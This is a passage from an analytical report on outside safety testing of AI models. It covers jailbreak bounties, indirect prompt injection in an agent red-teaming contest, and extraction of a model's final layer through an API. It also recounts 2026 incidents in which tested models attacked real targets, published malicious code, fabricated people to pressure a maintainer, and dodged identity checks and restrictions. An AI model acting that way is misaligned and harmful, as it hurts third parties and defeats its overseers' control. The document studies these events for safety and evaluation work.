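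Tripadvisor was the first company to mention AI in its bug bounty, in December 2018, and it did so to exclude its AI product. Public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012, and academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model through queries, but Google and Microsoft didn't explicitly put such attacks in scope until 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection. Academics studied a related attack in 2019, and Asana, which makes work-management software, said in 2020 that it would consider reports of prompt injection.

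This is decent evidence that written policies followed public knowledge of the flaws. Some lag was inevitable, because a company can't write a rule about an attack that nobody has described. The earliest item in a larger collection also tends to be older, and there are far more papers on AI security than policies that mention it.

The lag doesn't show that anyone found a flaw late. Researchers could often report AI flaws under policies that never mentioned AI. Cursor, a coding tool, has such a policy, but its developers fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also have dealt with these flaws through private bounties and internal testing, which the study couldn't observe. To connect the lag with delay, someone would need to find researchers who discovered a flaw, looked for somewhere to report it, and gave up.

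### Anthropic's invited bounty and open challenge

Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic later ran two contests, one by invitation and one open to everybody, on the same type of safeguard, which uses classifiers to filter the main model's inputs and outputs.

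*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited bounty, and Anthropic's post of the same title (2025) gives the results of the open challenge.

| | Invited bounty | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months, announced August 2024 | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Entry | 405 people invited from 800 applications | Anyone |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question; 13,960 in all |
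| Effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours by the 339; over 10,000 by everyone |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers had passed | Immediate automated grading |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid | Up to $20,000 per prize; $55,000 paid |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |

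The invited participants found one serious flaw they weren't looking for, a programming error that let the system keep showing text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count this as a jailbreak, but it would have helped anyone attacking a real product. Anthropic also learned about its scoring, because many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading rather than the safeguards.

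In the first five days of the open challenge, no one got through all eight questions. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that only one of them had used a truly universal jailbreak, but it paid all four.

The numbers are far too small to show that the crowd found what the invited experts had missed. If universal jailbreaks turn up once in every 3,700 hours, as they did in the open challenge, the invited group's 4,720 hours should produce an average of 1.28. The chance of finding none would then be e^(−1.28), or 28%, so the invited group could easily have found none even if its system had been no harder to break.

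The system in the earlier bug bounty was probably harder to break than the one in the open challenge. Sharma and colleagues used a prototype there that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product. By the time of the open challenge, Anthropic had developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Participants in the challenge also had to get answers to fewer questions and could check each attempt immediately. Their one disadvantage was that Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

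The contests do differ clearly in speed. The invited group put in a total of roughly 79 hours a day, while the 339 open participants put in about 530. If both groups were equally skilled and a jailbreak took 3,700 hours of searching, the invited group would need 47 days to find it and the open group seven. Openness would then save 40 days by adding hours of searching each day.

### How many hours does a serious finding take?

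For the open challenge, the simplest estimate is 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak. Counting the borderline case halves this to 1,850 hours, and counting the time of all 13,960 users raises it to more than 10,000. Chance adds even more uncertainty than these choices do. Because the simplest estimate is based on only one universal jailbreak, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 660 hours to about 146,000.

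The figure also does not show how long a successful person needs. In a later round, participants spent about 1,736 hours in total and reported one serious flaw, which took its finder 30 hours. Most of the remaining hours, roughly 1,700, went to people who found nothing serious, many of whom may have tried the same things. The total is useful to a company planning a bounty, but an attacker deciding whether to try would care about the 30 hours.

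That later round was one of several. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a May 2025 programme that offered invited participants up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had not yet released. Another invited programme began on 22 May with Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports results for four generations of the safeguard. It counts a finding as high-risk if the model answered more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

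| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk findings | Attempts per finding | Findings that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The first row shows that invited participants could still break this type of safeguard once it refused far less ordinary traffic than the 2024 prototype. The four jailbreaks that got answers to every question took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' estimates.

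The newer safeguards look stronger, but the last improvement could be due to chance. If the production version had been as weak as the two-stage check, participants would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts.

The bounty result in the third row is misleading on its own. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage check without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The large number of attempts in the bounty didn't make up for a lack of particular skills and equipment. This fits the theory Maillart and colleagues favour, that each new kind of tester finds things others can't. It is also a good reason not to treat a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak as proof of safety.

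### The Gray Swan competition

The largest contest tested AI agents instead of chatbots. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, held it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, trying to make an agent break its rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes. An automated judge made the first decision on each attempt, and experts from the British and American AI institutes handled appeals.

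That is one success for every 29 attempts, at a cost of less than $3 each. In Anthropic's bounties, a high-risk finding took at least 53,000 attempts, mostly because extracting detailed weapons information through several layers of defence is much harder than making a shopping agent buy something forbidden. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

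The 62,000 successful attacks exploited fewer than 62,000 distinct weaknesses, possibly far fewer. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, which gave people a reason to reuse one that worked, and the organisers found clusters of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several tasks and models. With 22 models and 44 tasks, there were also at most 968 combinations to break.

Still, the contest's participants broke every model in a month and found an attack that worked for every type of forbidden behaviour. Several of the models were not yet public, so outsiders tested them before release without ever signing an agreement with the developers. Few other arrangements have given so many people such early access. But the organisers hid the models' names, so a participant who broke an unreleased model could not have told the public which one it was.

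### Can a bounty replace independent access?

Bounties can help people find flaws sooner, particularly when companies include unreleased systems. They also reach people no developer would think to choose as assessors. But in all of these contests, the organisers decided in advance what counted as a flaw. Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks on weapons questions in its rounds. A participant who noticed Claude lying about its work could have reported it, because Anthropic's policy welcomes reports on any safety concern, but would not have won a prize.

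A company that sets the scope of a bug bounty usually also judges the results. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, and published a draft scale for rating them. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to develop the scale. It adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other three scores.

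These are sensible measures of danger, and Anthropic has asked outsiders to criticise them. But under the fourth, availability, a technique can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is public, so a researcher who publishes a flaw raises its official severity. The company's judgement can also be hard to check. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. That may well be right, but the public had no neutral party to confirm it.

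Companies also have considerable control over when the public hears about the results. Anthropic asked people in the open challenge to follow its disclosure policy. Three days after the challenge ended, it announced that participants had beaten its safeguards, and it later named the winners. Results from the invited rounds took longer to come out. The first row of the table of later rounds probably includes the May 2025 bounty, which used the same model. Cunningham and colleagues published that row's 13 findings in January 2026.

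Independent testers who rely on ordinary access can lose it when a company withdraws the product. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security firm 0DIN had found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Anthropic then suspended the model after another jailbreak drew regulators' attention, and 0DIN had to stop testing. Hall expected the count to rise once access returned. 0DIN has an interest in publicising such numbers, but the loss of access clearly interrupted its search. The suspension also kept attackers out.

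Some of the most important outside discoveries would not have fitted into a contest. Betley's team, for example, came across emergent misalignment by accident. The contests described here gave participants a finished system and a list of things to make it do. A bounty on those terms rewards people for answering the company's questions faster. It leaves questions that nobody at the company has thought of to researchers who have the access and freedom to investigate them.

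## What do the limits protect, and what would wider access cost?

Developers have real reasons to restrict access. A model that doesn't refuse requests would be useful to a criminal, and a tester who can study a model's safety filters learns how to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues describe both risks and add that evaluators who work for several companies could carry what they learn at one to the next. They think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries could probably contain these risks. However, a company can't take back stolen weights, though it can still fix a flaw that outsiders find three months late.

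The risk of a leak also grows with the number of testers. Suppose each tester with deep access had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something vital (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 1% with ten testers and 63% with 1,000. A developer could therefore trust each tester and still reasonably object to having many.

Nobody has a reliable figure to replace the 0.1%. A study from RUSI, a British defence think tank, examined the security of evaluators' access, including the danger from state-sponsored hackers. Co-author Louise Marie Hurel said the risks "remain poorly mapped", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

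Developers also want time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it. This is a good reason to delay publication for a while, but it doesn't justify stopping people from looking for flaws.

### How much can an API give away?

Even ordinary access can leak secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only the API to recover the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

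Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses its calculations into a list of h numbers. The final layer, W, turns these into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. Babbage has an h of 2,048, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. However many sets of scores someone collects, they contain only h independent patterns. Counting the patterns gives h, a clue to the model's size, and the patterns can be used to recover W, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from the scores. OpenAI's API didn't show all the scores, but the team could work them out by combining a feature that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens with one that let customers make chosen tokens more likely.

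The team also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the values of h and asked the team not to publish them.

This is good evidence that an interface can expose what a company wants to hide, but the researchers recovered only one layer and saw no obvious way to recover more. They knew of no immediate practical use for the layer, and they left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than training a rival model on the original's answers, which any customer can attempt.

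The team asked OpenAI for permission beforehand, deleted the data afterwards, and held back publication until defences were in place. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the companies had time for repairs without stopping the research. But the need for permission limited the work, since the five OpenAI models were the only commercial ones the team was allowed to attack.

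The choice of defence affects other researchers. For example, removing word probabilities from an API would make memorization harder to study. Carlini and colleagues suggested a narrower restriction that would let customers use either feature, but not both in the same query. Their attack was ten times cheaper when it used both.

### The July 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, two organisations that test models learned that some of them had attacked real targets during hacking exercises.

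One was AISI, which ran seven models 122 times on simulated company networks. It left internet access on so the models could download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

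OpenAI (2026) describes the other two actions, which GPT-5.6 Sol took in a single run. The model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also put a server carrying attack code on the public internet, though the set-up didn't work. Its instructions listed the networks it could attack and several it could not, but didn't explain how it was allowed to use the internet.

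Some commentators thought it unsurprising that models told to hack had hacked. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who could read some of the prompts because AISI had released them, thought it fair to say that the models had exceeded their authorized scope (Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In some runs, AISI had mistakenly made the exercise harder, leading the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the model also exceeded its scope in runs with the correct instructions.

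The other organisation was Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for several developers. Its exercise was meant to be isolated, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real domain. OpenAI reports that one of its models mistook the real website for part of the simulation, broke into it, and then operated the site with credentials it had found.

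| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental, and contrary to the models' instructions |
| Misuse filters | Off | Off |
| Frequency | 10 of 122 runs | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
| Longest time before anyone noticed | About three days | About seven months |
| Who noticed | AISI's security team | Anthropic, while reviewing old transcripts |

Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of what went wrong at Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, the one with the matching name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. If Anthropic's account is right, the open connection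 was a bigger fault than the name. Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame this schedule, but the schedule leaves little time to check the set-up, so short testing windows may make tests less safe as well as less thorough.

### What the incidents say about discovery

Lack of access didn't delay discovery at Irregular. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but months of routine work missed the incidents. It noticed nothing until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs, and within a day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic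 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Deep access led to a discovery at AISI. Nobody could have seen this behaviour in a version whose filters blocked it, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened at Irregular. AISI told the public a week after its security team raised the alarm. But the same access also put a stranger's software project at risk.

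Later work suggests that researchers can study such behaviour more safely once they know about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly. However, the researchers already knew what to recreate, and a closed simulation might not have prompted anyone to look for the behaviour.

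The incidents also strengthen the case for restricting access to unfiltered models. AISI and Irregular were both acting in good faith and have specialist security staff. A small university lab with the same model might not have noticed the unusual traffic. A developer deciding who should get such a model therefore needs to know whether a tester can contain it, as well as whether the tester is honest.

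AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October, it was resuming most of the work, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and changing how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra was released during the pause, which lasted about two months, so AISI's own precautions may explain some of the 25 days between that release and its study of the model.

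The Trump administration has reportedly removed another obstacle by dropping its request that American companies withhold new models from AISI. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)), 17 days after the request became public.

Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves outside tests that involve internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should monitor and stop these tests and report incidents.

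### Do the limits slow attackers?

Terms of service are unlikely to stop someone who has already accepted the greater legal risk of fraud or a break-in. Bans, identity checks and rate limits, however, don't depend on the attacker's willingness to obey.

A rate limit can slow an attack, but spreading the queries across several accounts shortens the delay. In the work on OpenAI's API, finding h took up to 40 million queries for each version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At 60 requests a minute, the invented cap used earlier, that would take one account up to roughly 15 months and twenty accounts about 23 days. To prevent this, a company would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which Carlini and colleagues warn could seriously threaten privacy. They add that systems for spotting hostile patterns of queries are often vulnerable to attack themselves.

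The testing incidents show, in a small but unusually detailed record, how an attacker dealt with identity checks. To publish its malicious package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number or raise the money to buy one, but it eventually found an email provider that accepted it without one, so a single lenient provider was enough to get round the phone check. In the AISI test, GitHub's restrictions didn't stop the attack, but the model used the anonymity network Tor to get round some of them, and that traffic set off the alarm that ended the run.

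Neither case involved an AI company's own checks, and a criminal gang has money and phone numbers it could use to get past them. If a developer bans the gang, it can switch to one of the best open-weight models, which AISI found to be only months behind at hacking. Even a perfect ban would give defenders only a few months' head start on attacks of that kind. That could still help a lot if they use the time to fix their software.

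Criminals can also replace banned accounts and treat the cost as a business expense, which university researchers generally can't do. Because determined attackers can already get the same access, exempting known researchers from account bans on the ordinary product would give up little protection.

### Can repairs keep up?

More testers would send more reports, and someone has to read and reproduce them and fix the flaws they describe. In a hypothetical example, a company can repair 10 flaws a week but receives 12 valid reports. After a year it has a backlog of 104, and a new report waits more than 10 weeks. After about 15 months, the wait exceeds the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publication, and they start publishing unrepaired flaws. Doubling the number of testers at that point could make users less safe for a while.

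Fixes for ordinary software already come fairly close to that deadline. In the browser study, Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix a flaw. AI tools that find flaws automatically will put more pressure on developers wherever repairs still depend on people, though AI can help with repairs too.

A backlog is a better reason to hire more engineers and deal with the worst flaws first than to discourage reports, because attackers can still find a flaw that nobody has reported. How long a company can safely wait to fix a flaw depends on how soon someone else will find it. With the API leak, a separate group found the same weakness at about the same time as Carlini's team.

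### Safer ways to give access

A developer could give vetted researchers accounts that are exempt from automatic bans and have higher rate limits. Charnock and colleagues describe controls that would suit such accounts, including automatic expiry, access only to what the work requires, and a record of everything the user does. It isn't settled who should do the vetting. A developer might exclude its critics, and an outside body would need the expertise to judge whether an applicant can contain a dangerous model.

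For the most sensitive material, researchers could work in a secure facility. Other industries already use supervised document rooms, escorts and background checks. These measures make theft harder, but they take up the developer's staff time and exclude people who can't travel or stay for long. A secure facility is also poorly suited to finding flaws that take months to uncover.

A restricted interface could give researchers grey-box or even white-box access while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. But every extra number the interface returns could reveal something about the model. The API leak came from two features that had seemed harmless, so developers would have to check combinations of features as well as each one alone.

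An interface can also be too restrictive for useful testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A researcher limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger, even with full access to the model's internals.

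Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them, the questions or close variants could end up in training data, and a later model might pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. But when a closed model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can normally read whatever the evaluator sends.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer's hardware, could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the tests to its developer. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that it had run a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient at large calculations before companies can rely on them widely. Current enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at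 the same time.

Private tests would also be harder to supervise. Anthropic found the break-ins at Irregular because it could read the transcripts. If the tests had been fully private, it would have had to rely on Irregular to notice them. An evaluator could monitor its own tests, as AISI now does, but a small team may not be able to watch thousands of runs. A compromise would be to keep the transcripts encrypted and let the developer open a run's transcript only if an automatic monitor detected that the run had contacted an outside system. The evaluator would then risk exposing a few test questions instead of all of them, though both sides would have to trust the monitor.
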